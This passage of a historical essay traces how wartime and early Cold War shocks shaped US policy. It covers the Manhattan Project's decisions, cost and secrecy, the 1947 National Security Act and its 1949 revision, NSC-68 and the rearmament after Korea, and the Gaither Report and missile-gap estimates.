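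In May Bush's advisers considered four ways of making bomb material: gaseous diffusion, centrifuges, electromagnetic separation, and a uranium pile that would produce plutonium, a newly discovered element. They recommended pursuing all four because they could not tell which would work first. The MAUD Committee had dismissed all but gaseous diffusion. Bush had accepted the committee's judgement that a bomb was possible but had not adopted its plan. The uranium pile method later supplied the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

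In June Roosevelt approved an $85 million programme. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge of construction because the project needed an organization that knew how to build factories on this scale. On 13 August, 308 days after Bush's October meeting, the Corps established the Manhattan Engineer District. Its first commander, Colonel James Marshall, was cautious and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. The project's priority for scarce materials was also too low.

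On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had acted to obtain the site and secured a higher priority rating. According to Book Summaries, which condenses his memoir, he got the top rating, AAA, from Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, by threatening to recommend abandoning the project if the Board would not cooperate. The story is Groves's own and flatters him, but Bush made much the same argument in December, warning that delays over materials might leave the project with no wartime use.

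Groves ordered production plants before the research was finished. On 1 December 1942, a day before Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, he told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plutonium facilities. By then the project had dropped the centrifuge. The other three methods went ahead, largely without the usual pilot plants.

### The money and the secrecy

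The programme's estimated cost rose with its ambitions. Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), dated 15 December, put the total at about $400 million. Gosling gives $500 million for the version that reached Roosevelt, who approved it on 28 December. The estimate had risen partly because scientists now wanted 15 to 25 kilograms of material for each bomb instead of 5 to 10, and partly because more methods were still under consideration than the one or two Bush had hoped for by then. By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion.

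The MAUD Committee estimated that a single plant would cost £5 million, or about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. The Manhattan Project cost about a hundred times as much, though the comparison is rough because the estimate covered only one plant. The committee's projected date was also more than a year and a half too early. An accurate estimate might well have stopped the project in October 1941, when Roosevelt was authorizing only research and planning.

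Congress could not object to the cost because hardly anyone there knew of it. Robert Patterson (1945), the Under Secretary of War, recorded that the money came from Corps of Engineers appropriations and from a fund for "Expediting Production". He and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, discussed the project with a House subcommittee only in general terms, in closed sessions. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson explains that when officials asked for money specifically for the bomb in 1944, congressional leaders placed $800 million under "Expediting Production", and only seven or eight legislators knew. She found no sign in the floor debates that anyone questioned it. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating wartime waste, became suspicious, but the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asked him to trust the department.

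Because the Manhattan Project was secret, Groves faced no open contest for control like the one that followed Sputnik, and the project operated under presidential approvals and Army orders. Congress did not give atomic energy a permanent organization until 1946, when it created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

### Whether Pearl Harbor made the difference

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, 59 days after Roosevelt told Bush to speed up the work. By then Bush had also forwarded Compton's third review. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Bush explained to the NDRC on 28 November why he wanted to move the uranium programme out of that committee. The attack caused none of these steps and provided no information about atomic bombs.

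Its effect on the decision to begin production is harder to judge. The physicist Cameron Reed notes that the official historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson dated the fundamental decision to 9 October. Wellerstein puts more weight on mid-1942, because several countries had research programmes but only the United States went on to production. Gosling sees a series of commitments, each making the next harder to refuse, rather than a single decision.

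Historians usually give the date of Roosevelt's handwritten "OK" to Bush as 19 January 1942 and treat the note as a reply to Compton's review. But Reed thinks the month may read "Jun", in which case the note would concern the $85 million plan.

Wellerstein's distinction between research and production seems the most useful. Roosevelt expanded the research in peacetime but expressly withheld permission for production until after the United States entered the war. Gosling writes that the project, previously short of money and without deadlines, had plenty of money but too little time by the spring of 1942. Without Pearl Harbor, the United States would probably still have had a serious research programme, but factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars would have been much less certain.

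### The German programme

Fear of a German bomb drove the project from the start, but the Americans knew very little about German work. Einstein had pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines, and the MAUD Committee knew that Germany was trying to obtain heavy water, which is useful in some kinds of uranium pile. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps to find out. In December he still called enemy progress "substantially unknown", though he thought Germany might be as much as a year ahead.

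The scientists filled this gap by reasoning from their own results. The MAUD Committee observed that its approach would probably occur to "any capable physicist", so every finding that made an Allied bomb look easier also made a German one look more likely. But a government also had to decide to spend a fortune on the idea.

The German government never settled on a coherent strategy for nuclear research. From 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos investigated German science and found that the nuclear programme had not gone beyond the laboratory. According to the notes to *The Manhattan Project*, it had foundered by mid-1942, at about the time Roosevelt approved production. The Americans had seriously misjudged the enemy, but this doesn't fit the usual pattern of threat inflation, since Bush told his superiors how little he knew.

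Groves later recalled that Roosevelt asked in late December 1944 whether the bomb could be ready for use against Germany, and that he told Roosevelt it would not be ready until the following summer. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans used both finished bombs against Japan. Bush had never considered Japan a comparable competitor in the race to build a bomb.

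## Why the National Security Act came almost six years after Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Pacific Fleet's base in Hawaii, killing more than 2,400 Americans and sinking or damaging 21 ships. The National Security Act became law 2,057 days later, on 26 July 1947. It gave the United States a Secretary of Defense, a National Security Council, the CIA and a separate Air Force. The delay had two main causes. Wartime powers let President Roosevelt rearrange the armed forces at once without deciding who would control them in peacetime. After the war, the Army and the Navy took more than a year to agree on that question.

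### What changed during the war

Within ten days of the attack, the commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, had lost their posts, and the Navy had taken command of the Army's forces there. The Senate had the report of the first official inquiry, by the Roberts Commission (1942), by 28 January. Congress had already passed the First War Powers Act, which let the president move functions between agencies until six months after the war. In March 1942, a reorganization of the War Department, which ran the Army, made the Army Air Forces one of the Army's three main commands.

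The Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee of the most senior officers, began meeting in February 1942. *The Department of Defense* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 1978), a collection of official documents, describes how the committee advised Roosevelt directly on strategy without a formal charter. Overseas, unified commands put land, sea and air forces under one officer. In June Roosevelt created the Office of Strategic Services (OSS) for espionage, sabotage and research.

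None of these wartime arrangements had a secure legal basis in peacetime. President Truman closed the OSS by executive order in autumn 1945. That December he warned Congress that the War and Navy Departments would return to their prewar organization when the war powers lapsed. He also expected the Joint Chiefs to agree less often once they were competing for smaller budgets.

### The warnings before the attack

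Congress put off its own inquiry until the war ended. A joint committee heard 44 witnesses between November 1945 and May 1946, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack*. It found that officers in Washington and Hawaii had known an air attack was possible. In March 1941, two of the commanders in Hawaii had written a joint estimate that included the possibility of a surprise air attack on the fleet.

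The best source on Japanese plans was Magic, the code name for Japanese diplomatic messages that the Army and Navy intercepted and decoded. The Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946) collects what the committee found about Magic and other warnings:

- Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report at least twice a week, at irregular times, on the ships in Pearl Harbor. Intelligence officers in Washington had the messages but did not send them to Hawaii.
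- Between 3 and 6 December Kimmel received four reports that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes, which most experts took to mean war. He did not tell Short, although Short's assistant intelligence officer heard of it from the Navy.
- By 2 December the Navy's radio analysts had no reliable information on four Japanese aircraft carriers. Kimmel accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters.
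- On 6 December the FBI passed on a telephone call in which someone in Japan asked about aircraft, searchlights and ships in Hawaii. Short and his intelligence chief suggested that the officer who brought it to them was perhaps "too intelligence conscious".
- On the morning of the attack, Army radar detected the incoming planes more than 130 miles away.

Secrecy made it harder to put these pieces together. The general in charge of the Army's intelligence branch was not allowed to see Magic, though one of his subordinates delivered it to others. Two admirals in Washington thought Kimmel was receiving it and did not check for more than six months. In Hawaii, Short assumed the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel assumed the Army would have its radar, guns and fighters on alert.

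The warnings look clearer in a list than they did in 1941. Many witnesses told the committee that only a very small share of the available information pointed to Pearl Harbor. Roberta Wohlstetter made this the centre of her explanation in her 1962 study, *Pearl Harbor*. She distinguished signals, the clues to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading clues around them. Many clues in 1941 pointed to a Japanese advance into Southeast Asia or Siberia. The useful clues were spread across several agencies, and bureaucracy and secrecy kept anyone from putting them together.

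The committee and Wohlstetter drew different practical lessons. The committee recommended fully integrating Army and Navy intelligence and staffing it with long-serving specialists. It also wanted a single commander at every military and naval outpost, according to a July 1946 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Wohlstetter was less hopeful about warning. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *First Lady of Intelligence*, she advised governments to prepare responses that would make sense even if the signs of an attack proved false. A central agency can bring scattered clues together, but it also receives more noise.

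The committee only partly accepted the argument that the system was to blame, because no system could make up for a lack of alertness and imagination. The Central Intelligence Group left that caveat out of its list of major conclusions, which began with the need to centralize authority over intelligence. The group had a stake in the matter because Truman had created it by directive in January 1946 to coordinate the departments' intelligence, and it still had no statute.

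The campaign for unification was already under way when the committee's report came out on 20 July 1946. Seven months earlier, Truman had asked Congress for a single department, citing Pearl Harbor and saying that the country had "paid a high price" for lacking unified direction. One of his nine reasons for the merger, the need for a single commander at each outlying base, directly addressed the failure in Hawaii. Most of the others concerned budgets, supply, research, training and the status of air power, and came from the experience of the whole war.

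### Three years of bargaining

The idea of merging the services was much older than Pearl Harbor. *The Historical Evolution of Our National Security Organization* (Eberstadt, 1954) counts about thirty earlier suggestions and bills over 25 years. The War Department proposed a single department of the armed forces in April 1944, and the Navy asked for more study. A House committee decided that the middle of a war was the wrong time to choose. A year later, a committee of the Joint Chiefs favoured a single department, with one member dissenting, but the chiefs themselves could not agree and sent Truman separate memoranda.

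Many admirals feared that an Army-dominated system would favour long-range, land-based bombers, as EBSCO notes, and the Marine Corps feared for its existence. In May 1945 the chairman of the Senate's naval committee suggested to Navy Secretary James Forrestal that he needed an alternative to the merger. Forrestal turned to his friend Ferdinand Eberstadt, who had helped run wartime production.

Eberstadt finished his report on 25 September 1945. He recommended three departments, including a new one for air, rather than a single department. Committees would coordinate them: a National Security Council for foreign and military policy, a National Security Resources Board for industry and manpower, and the Joint Chiefs for strategy. He also proposed a central intelligence agency. Time's *Army Navy Merger Down to Planning* explains that the Navy hoped to use this plan to confine the reorganization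 to the highest level of government.

In October the Army presented a plan by General J. Lawton Collins for one Secretary and one Chief of Staff, who would command all the armed forces. Truman's message of 19 December followed the Army's position closely, though he promised that the Navy would keep its carrier aircraft and the Marines.

Congress was as divided as the services, because each service had its own committees. The Senate's military committee approved a merger bill by 13 votes to 2 in May 1946. Two days later the chairmen of the two naval committees, David Walsh and Carl Vinson, wrote to Forrestal that Congress was unlikely to pass it. They argued that a single Secretary and Chief of Staff would hold too much power, and compared the arrangement to a dictatorship. They also blamed Britain's loss of two large warships on its decision to put naval aviation under the Royal Air Force.

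Truman had told Forrestal and Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, to find a compromise. On 31 May they reported agreement on eight points, including Eberstadt's council and a central intelligence agency. The Army had also dropped its demand for a single Chief of Staff. Truman decided the four remaining disputes on 15 June, three for the Army and one for the Navy by Time magazine's count. But the Navy's witnesses kept opposing the bill in July, and the Senate adjourned without voting on it.

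| Dispute | War Department | Navy | Truman, June 1946 | Act of 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian control | One department under one Secretary | Separate departments and a coordinator with limited powers | One department | Three departments under a Secretary with general authority |
| Air Force | A separate service | Preferably none | A separate service | A separate service |
| Land-based planes for patrols at sea | Air Force | Navy | Air Force | Navy |
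| Marine Corps | Landings without sustained land fighting | Landings and limited land campaigns | The Navy's version | Close to the Navy's version |

Patterson and Forrestal finally agreed on 16 January 1947 that there would be a Secretary of National Defense, but that each service would have its own department and run its own affairs. They meant to leave the services' functions to an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. The House instead wrote the main functions into the law, which gave the Marines and naval aviation firmer protection. It also let the departments keep every power that the Act did not expressly give to the Secretary. Truman signed the Act the day after the final vote.

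### What the Act created, and the repairs of 1949

The Secretary of Defense headed the National Military Establishment, which was not a department. He could set "general" policy and direction for the Army, Navy and Air Force, but he had only three special assistants, and the law barred him from having a military staff. The service secretaries could take their objections to the president as long as they told the Secretary of Defense first.

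The National Security Council was to advise the president on combining domestic, foreign and military policy. Its members were the president, the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense, the three service secretaries and the chairman of the resources board. The Joint Chiefs gained a legal charter and a staff of up to 100 officers, but no chairman.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) took over the staff and records of the Central Intelligence Group and reported to the Council. It could evaluate intelligence from across the government, but it had no police powers, and the departments kept their own intelligence services. The Pearl Harbor committee's main recommendation on intelligence had been to integrate the Army's and Navy's services, but Congress added a new agency instead. The limits on the CIA's authority over other agencies were still in dispute when Congress reorganized intelligence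 in 2004.

Forrestal, who had argued for a weak Secretary of Defense, became the first to hold the post. By February 1948 he was telling Truman that he needed a deputy and that rivalry between the services was doing damage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Quiet Coup of 1949*. In his first annual report he asked Congress to delete the word "general" from the description of his powers. Eberstadt also changed his mind. He led a review of the new system for a government commission under former president Herbert Hoover and recommended much the same changes.

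The House armed services committee postponed the resulting bill in July 1949 while it waited for an investigation of the B-36 bomber. Truman tried to pressure the committee into acting by submitting most of the changes as a reorganization plan under a different law. Congress then passed a compromise, which he signed on 10 August.

| | 1947 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | National Military Establishment with three executive departments | Department of Defense with three military departments inside it |
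| Secretary's authority | "General" direction and control | Direction and control |
| Senior civilian staff | Three special assistants | A deputy and three assistant secretaries |
| Joint Chiefs | No chairman, up to 100 staff officers | A chairman, up to 210 staff officers |
| Service secretaries on the Council | Automatic seats | No automatic seats |

The new law still required separate administration of the three services and ruled out a single Chief of Staff over them. Eisenhower was dealing with the same interservice rivalries in 1958.

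### Self-interest or the Cold War?

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *Flawed by Design* that the new agencies performed badly because their designers were protecting their own interests. Ingram Academic's summary of the book describes her three cases. The Navy crippled the Joint Chiefs from the start. The State, War, Navy and Justice Departments kept the CIA weak to protect their own intelligence services. The National Security Council was an accidental product of the compromise, and was the only one of the three to overcome its origins, because later presidents used loopholes in the Act to rebuild its staff.

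Much of the documentary record supports her. The Army gave up a single Chief of Staff in order to get an agreement, and the CIA provisions protected the departments' own services. But the Council was less of an accident than she suggests. Eberstadt designed it for a stated purpose, and by May 1946 even the Navy's allies in Congress thought that nearly everyone wanted some way to coordinate foreign and military policy.

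Historians who give more weight to the emerging Cold War argue that bargaining alone cannot explain why Congress accepted a permanent peacetime security apparatus. The country had demobilized and lost interest after earlier wars. This time, relations with the Soviet Union broke down while the services were still arguing, and in March 1947 Truman asked Congress to help Greece and Turkey resist communism. On this view, the services shaped the details of a system that the Soviet threat had made necessary.

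The order of events limits that argument. Eberstadt had proposed most of the institutions by September 1945, and in his message that December Truman referred to future aggressors without naming the Soviet Union. The services reached their final agreement two months before Truman's speech on Greece and Turkey. In January 1947 Patterson and Forrestal told Truman that the need to agree was "now even greater", but they gave no reason, though the Cold War may have been one. It also helped that in 1947 a single Senate committee on the armed services replaced the separate military and naval committees, so the Navy's allies could no longer stall the bill in a committee of their own.

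Zegart's theory better explains the form of the institutions, especially the weak Secretary and the limits on the CIA. It explains the changes of 1949 less well, when Forrestal and Eberstadt helped strengthen an office they had wanted to keep weak. Forrestal's interests had changed with his job, but Congress also had a year and a half of evidence that the original design worked poorly. The Cold War better explains why the country kept these institutions and later spent so much on them.

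The end of the war set the timetable for the Act, because the temporary wartime arrangements were about to expire. Pearl Harbor explains less of the Act than its prominence suggests, though it discredited divided command and scattered intelligence and brought the United States into the war in which the Joint Chiefs and unified commands proved their worth. The Act became law 692 days after Japan's surrender on 2 September 1945, just inside the two-year limit for a rapid reorganization.

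## How the Korean War released the money NSC-68 had asked for

Two shocks led to the American rearmament of the early 1950s. After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, officials wrote NSC-68, a long argument for rearmament, but President Truman did not fund it. North Korea invaded South Korea ten months after the test, and Truman asked for the first large sum within a month of the invasion.

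### The Soviet test

The Soviet Union tested its bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 without announcing it. Burr (2009) uses declassified records to reconstruct how the Americans found out. On 3 September an Air Force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive dust, and technicians later found traces on them. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. British planes then collected samples north of Scotland, and the Navy found further evidence in rainwater. Scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, 25 days after the test.

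The Soviet government had wanted to keep the test secret so that the United States would have no reason to speed up its own weapons work. It did not know that the Americans could detect it. The American detection system had been operating routinely only since that spring, so a test a year earlier might have gone undetected and caused no immediate shock.

American intelligence had called mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 a possible one. CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date three days before Truman announced the Soviet test. In October the agency's director told a congressional committee that the error was only a few months, which was roughly true if measured from the 1950 date. The 1953 date was wrong by almost four years, and a senator on the committee justifiably called the error a "very bad mis-estimate".

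### The hydrogen bomb and the policy review

The Soviet test started an argument about whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which would get its energy from fusing light atoms and could be far more powerful than a fission bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted research to begin at once. Others worried about the cost, the technical uncertainty and the moral consequences. Truman put the question to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. On 31 January 1950, 130 days after announcing the test, he accepted their advice to find out whether the weapon was feasible, and told the public that work on it would continue.

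He also sent Acheson and Johnson a secret letter that day, ordering a review of American policy in light of the Soviet bomb. The review produced the National Security Council's *NSC-68* (1950). Paul Nitze, who headed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff and later contributed to the Gaither Report, led the small group that wrote it in six weeks.

*The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Poole 1998) describes how the group came to ignore the budget. The military's representative first offered optimistic assumptions about the balance of forces, which fit existing spending limits. Nitze's staff took a darker view, and the military members came to agree. Johnson, who was enforcing Truman's spending cuts, knew little about the work. When the group tried to brief him on 22 March, he banged the table, refused to hear its conclusions and ended the meeting after 14 minutes. He endorsed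 the report in April, after the Joint Chiefs and the civilian heads of the services had done so.

### The argument for 1954

Nitze's group assumed that Soviet leaders sought to dominate the world and saw the United States as the only serious obstacle. They reasoned that a defeat of free institutions in any country was therefore a defeat of free institutions everywhere. The Soviet Union had 175 divisions and could overrun most of Western Europe if war came in 1950. It was also spending about twice as large a share of its economy on the military as the United States was.

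The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to devastate Britain and severely damage important parts of North America. That made 1954 the year of maximum danger if American programmes stayed as they were, and so the deadline for changing them. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. American analysts, who had predicted the first Soviet bomb too late, may therefore have overestimated how quickly the stockpile would grow.

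NSC-68 considered four courses: continuing as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, starting a preventive war, and rapidly building up the strength of the United States and its allies. It rejected the first three and argued that a build-up would deter attack and might eventually make the Soviet leaders willing to negotiate on acceptable terms.

NSC-68 contained no cost figures. Nobody had asked the drafting group for any, but its members had privately agreed that the military budget should rise from $13 billion a year to $35 billion or even $50 billion. Ojserkis, in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, thinks Johnson signed the report partly because it contained no numbers that anyone could later use against him. On 12 April Truman withheld approval and asked what the programmes would cost, saying he would not buy "a pig in a poke".

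### The objections

George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised the policy of containing Soviet power, thought economic and diplomatic measures were enough to carry it out. He believed that only certain regions were vital and that the balance of power was stable. In February he called for cuts in the "exorbitant cost of defense". Acheson sent him on a fact-finding trip to Latin America while the group was working. Ojserkis believes Acheson wanted him out of the way, although Kennan does not accuse him of this in his memoirs.

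Charles Bohlen, another Soviet specialist, doubted Nitze's view of Soviet aims. He was in Paris, nobody recalled him for the discussions, and he did not read the final report until 1951. In his memoirs he blamed an "overinterpretation of Communism's goal" for the network of about 450 bases that the United States had in 36 countries by 1955.

The Bureau of the Budget made the most detailed case against the report in May. William Schaub, a Bureau official, objected that the choice between freedom and slavery meant little in countries where people wanted land reform and saw Communist revolution as the only way to get it. He also argued that the report did not reflect the lessons of the Communist victory in China. The Bureau agreed that American forces needed strengthening, but it denied that the Soviet Union was close to military superiority, pointing to the American lead in bombers, ships and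 atomic weapons. It warned that a policy based mainly on force would keep requiring more. The Bureau was also defending its own work, since it had persuaded Truman to adopt the $13 billion ceiling, but its argument about China did not depend on the budget.

The president's Council of Economic Advisers thought the country could afford substantial new programmes without seriously threatening living standards, but doubted that Congress and the public would believe this.

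### Truman's budget before the invasion

In January 1950 Truman had asked Congress for $13.1 billion for defence in fiscal year 1951, which would begin on 1 July 1950. This gave the armed services nearly 10 per cent less than the year before. The request grew only slightly that spring. On 26 April Johnson asked for another $350 million, mostly for aircraft, after reportedly telling associates that he and Truman had shaken hands on ending his economy programme. NSC-68 may have influenced them, since Truman had read it two weeks earlier.

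If so, the effect was small. On 4 May Truman told reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller still, and that "we are not alarmed in any sense of the word". On 23 May he encouraged the director of the Budget Bureau to keep questioning the NSC-68 programme. On 1 June Johnson revised the spending limits for fiscal 1952, but they were still below the original request for 1951. On 22 June, three days before the invasion, Truman said the country could not pay for the 70-group Air Force that some in Congress wanted.

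### From $13 billion to $49 billion

North Korea attacked on 25 June. Truman committed American air, sea and ground forces within five days, and on 24 July he sent Congress the first of four requests for additional fiscal 1951 funds.

| Date | Request for fiscal 1951 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 1950 | Original defence budget | $13.1 billion |
| 24 July 1950 | First supplement | $10.5 billion |
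| 4 August 1950 | Second supplement | $1.2 billion |
| 1 December 1950 | Third supplement | $16.8 billion |
| 5 April 1951 | Fourth supplement | $6.5 billion |

Truman signed the first two supplements into law on 27 September, 94 days after the invasion. Congress also approved a separate request for $4 billion in military aid to allies, with about $3.5 billion for Western Europe and only $303 million for the Far East. This split supports Ojserkis's view that Truman was rearming mainly against the Soviet army in Europe, because the invasion had changed his estimate of what Soviet leaders would risk.

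Johnson lost his job on 12 September. On 29 September, 96 days after the invasion, the National Security Council adopted NSC-68's conclusions as policy for the next four or five years, leaving the details and costs of the programmes for later.

The pace of the buildup still depended on the fighting. In November, with the North Korean army broken and victory apparently close, the Joint Chiefs cut their manpower target for fiscal 1952 by almost 500,000. They restored the higher target after 26 Chinese divisions drove the American-led forces out of North Korea. On 14 December Truman approved a programme that brought the 1954 force goals forward to June 1952, and the next day he declared a national emergency.

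By June 1951 the Army had grown from 10 divisions to 18, the Air Force from 48 wings to 87, and the number of people in uniform from 1.45 million to 3.24 million. The appropriations in the table come from Poole, and the constant-dollar column adjusts them for consumer prices, which are only a rough guide to military costs. The last column, from GovInfo's *Historical Tables*, shows actual spending and includes foreign aid and other international programmes.

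| Fiscal year | Defence appropriations | In 1950 dollars | Defence and international spending as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $14.0 billion | $14 billion | 6.9% |
| 1951 | $49.4 billion | $47 billion | 8.7% |
| 1952 | $61.4 billion | $56 billion | 14.3% |
| 1953 | $46.6 billion | $42 billion | 15.1% |

Appropriations peaked a year before spending because factories needed time to turn contracts into weapons. Shortages of machine tools and late design changes held up production, and at the end of 1951 the services still had $38 billion not yet committed to contracts. That December Truman decided to stretch out the build-up. He kept to this decision after the Joint Chiefs protested that the period around 1954 would be the most dangerous and that the forces meant to meet the threat would not be ready until 1956.

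### Would spending have risen without Korea?

Most of the people involved thought the defence budget would have risen little, if at all, without the invasion of South Korea. Acheson doubted there would have been a similar increase, and Bohlen saw "absolutely no chance" of one. In July 1951, when he was asking Congress for money, Truman claimed that the United States would have increased its defence budget anyway, though by less. But in January 1953, about to leave office, he told a journalist that the invasion was Stalin's greatest error, because the United States would otherwise have disarmed completely.

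The budget papers from the spring of 1950 are better evidence, because officials wrote them before they knew war was coming, and they suggest a modest rise in spending. Before the invasion, according to Ojserkis, the committee estimating the cost of NSC-68 was considering about $3 billion more a year. The head of the Navy put the cost of his proposed forces for 1954 at $15.3 billion. On 20 June a Senate subcommittee recommended nearly $15.6 billion for fiscal 1951. Truman might have resisted even these figures, but they suggest that $16 billion would have been a good result for his opponents.

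The political scientist Samuel Huntington believed Truman privately accepted NSC-68 in the spring but thought a build-up was politically impossible. Ojserkis finds this unconvincing, because Truman wanted cuts more than Congress did. He had refused to spend Air Force money that Congress authorized the year before, and he kept looking for savings after reading the report.

NSC-68 also did not determine how large the build-up would be. In early July the Joint Chiefs thought 12 Army divisions and 69 Air Force wings would be enough by 1954 for the tasks it described. By September they wanted 18 divisions and 95 wings for the same tasks and year. The report had hardly changed, but the Joint Chiefs now expected more danger and had far less reason to worry about the budget ceiling.

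NSC-68 more plausibly influenced how officials understood the invasion. Teaching American History's *NSC 68* says the war secured the report's acceptance. The report in turn gave officials a reason to see an attack on a distant country as part of a worldwide Soviet campaign. Other interpretations were possible, and within days of the invasion the National Security Council's staff advised that it did not show a Soviet desire for general war. The Joint Chiefs objected that Korea might be one move in a larger Soviet plan. By January 1952, Truman was telling Congress in his *Annual Budget Message* (Truman Library) that the attack had made clear the Kremlin's willingness to use war.

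Truman did not need NSC-68 to reach that conclusion. He later explained his first reaction by recalling how concessions had encouraged Germany and Japan in the 1930s. The suspicion of Soviet involvement was partly correct, since Stalin had approved the North Korean plan. NSC-68 probably had more influence on what happened next, because it justified years of general rearmament, whereas the war alone might have justified only the forces needed to win it.

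NSC-68 fits Kingdon's account fairly well, since the proposal came before the policy window in which officials adopted it. But it was a set of principles, like the Budget Bureau's rules for designing agencies, which later shaped NASA. Officials worked out nearly all the programmes and costs after the Korean War began.

### After the armistice

The fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953, but defence spending did not return to its earlier level. FRED's *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment*, which uses a broader measure than the Pentagon's budget, puts it at $22.6 billion in 1950, $61.1 billion in 1953 and $52.4 billion in 1955. Adjusted for inflation, spending in 1955 was still about twice that of 1950. In 1962 defence spending was 9.2 per cent of GDP, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *National Defense and Veterans* (2003), and 2.8 million people were on active duty,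 nearly twice as many as in June 1950.

The Air Force gained most. It had 137 wings by 1957, while the Army shrank and the Navy stayed about the same size. American combat troops remained in South Korea and West Germany beyond the end of the Cold War.

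## The Gaither Report, the missile gap and exaggerated threat estimates

In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, President Eisenhower received the Gaither Report, which was similar to the NSC-68 report Truman had read seven years earlier. The new report, by a panel of private citizens, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy the American bomber force and called for a large build-up. Eisenhower rejected most of the build-up, but fear of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), persisted in American defence politics for almost four years. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, and later analysis put the number that summer at four.

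### What the Americans could see

The fear began with a real achievement, a successful Soviet ICBM test announced on 26 August 1957. Two days later, an American U-2 spy plane photographed the test site in Kazakhstan. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of CIA histories and documents, describes how analysts used radar and intercepted signals to work out the missile's approximate weight, thrust and warhead.

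They knew far less about how many missiles the Soviet Union was making or where it was putting them. The U-2 made only 24 flights over the country, and Eisenhower suspended them for 16 months, partly because of Soviet protests. The flights ended after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. Its targets included Plesetsk, a suspected launch site in the north.

Sherman Kent chaired the board that drafted the National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint forecasts. In a February 1961 note, printed in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the missile was too important to leave out.

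### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

Where the estimators lacked information, they relied on assumptions they had already made about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They used the factory's floor space to calculate how fast production could grow, then added a second factory that nobody had seen. They also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to attack a wide range of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. The 1956 estimate was that the Soviet Union could have 500 within four or five years.

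CIA economists then studied the bombers' tail numbers. The last digits ran only from 0 to 4, which suggested that the factory built planes in batches of five instead of the ten that the Air Force assumed. This discredited the bomber forecast, but the belief about Soviet aims persisted. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. According to Kaplan, the November 1957 estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if it hurried. The CIA review describes a December estimate with an even earlier date, between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

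These were estimates of what the Soviet Union could build, given its factories, skills and an assumed level of effort. Military planners need such an upper limit, but it is misleading to compare it with the actual American schedule, which was 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Such a comparison can produce a gap even when both countries are building at the same speed.

Evidence from tests, factories and construction sites suggested that the Soviet Union was not building missiles as quickly as predicted. By the summer of 1958 it had tested only six ICBMs. A panel of missile experts had expected a total of 30 to 40 tests by July 1959, but there had been only 25 by August, so the panel concluded that this was not a crash programme. CIA analysts calculated that deploying 500 missiles on the predicted schedule might take as many as 500,000 construction workers, but they could find no sign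 of such an effort.

### What the Gaither panel asked for

The National Security Council commissioned the Gaither study in April 1957, before the Soviet test, as part of a review of civilian shelters. H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer, organized the panel, and Robert Sprague, a businessman, took over when Gaither fell ill. More than ninety people took part. They presented their report on 7 November. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production printed it in 1976 as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*.

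The panel thought the Soviet Union had probably passed the United States in ICBM development. It said that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to launch a missile attack to which the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force, would be "almost completely vulnerable". The panel called the next two years critical and proposed two groups of measures.

| Purpose | Main proposals | Cost, 1959–1963 |
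|---|---|---|
| Protect and enlarge the nuclear force (highest value) | Bombers ready to leave within 7 to 22 minutes, more bases, and shelters for planes; 600 ICBMs instead of 80; 240 intermediate-range missiles instead of 60; about 18 Polaris missile submarines instead of 6 | $19.09 billion |
| Protect civilians (somewhat lower value) | Fallout shelters across the country, stronger air defences, and a missile defence for cities | $25.13 billion |
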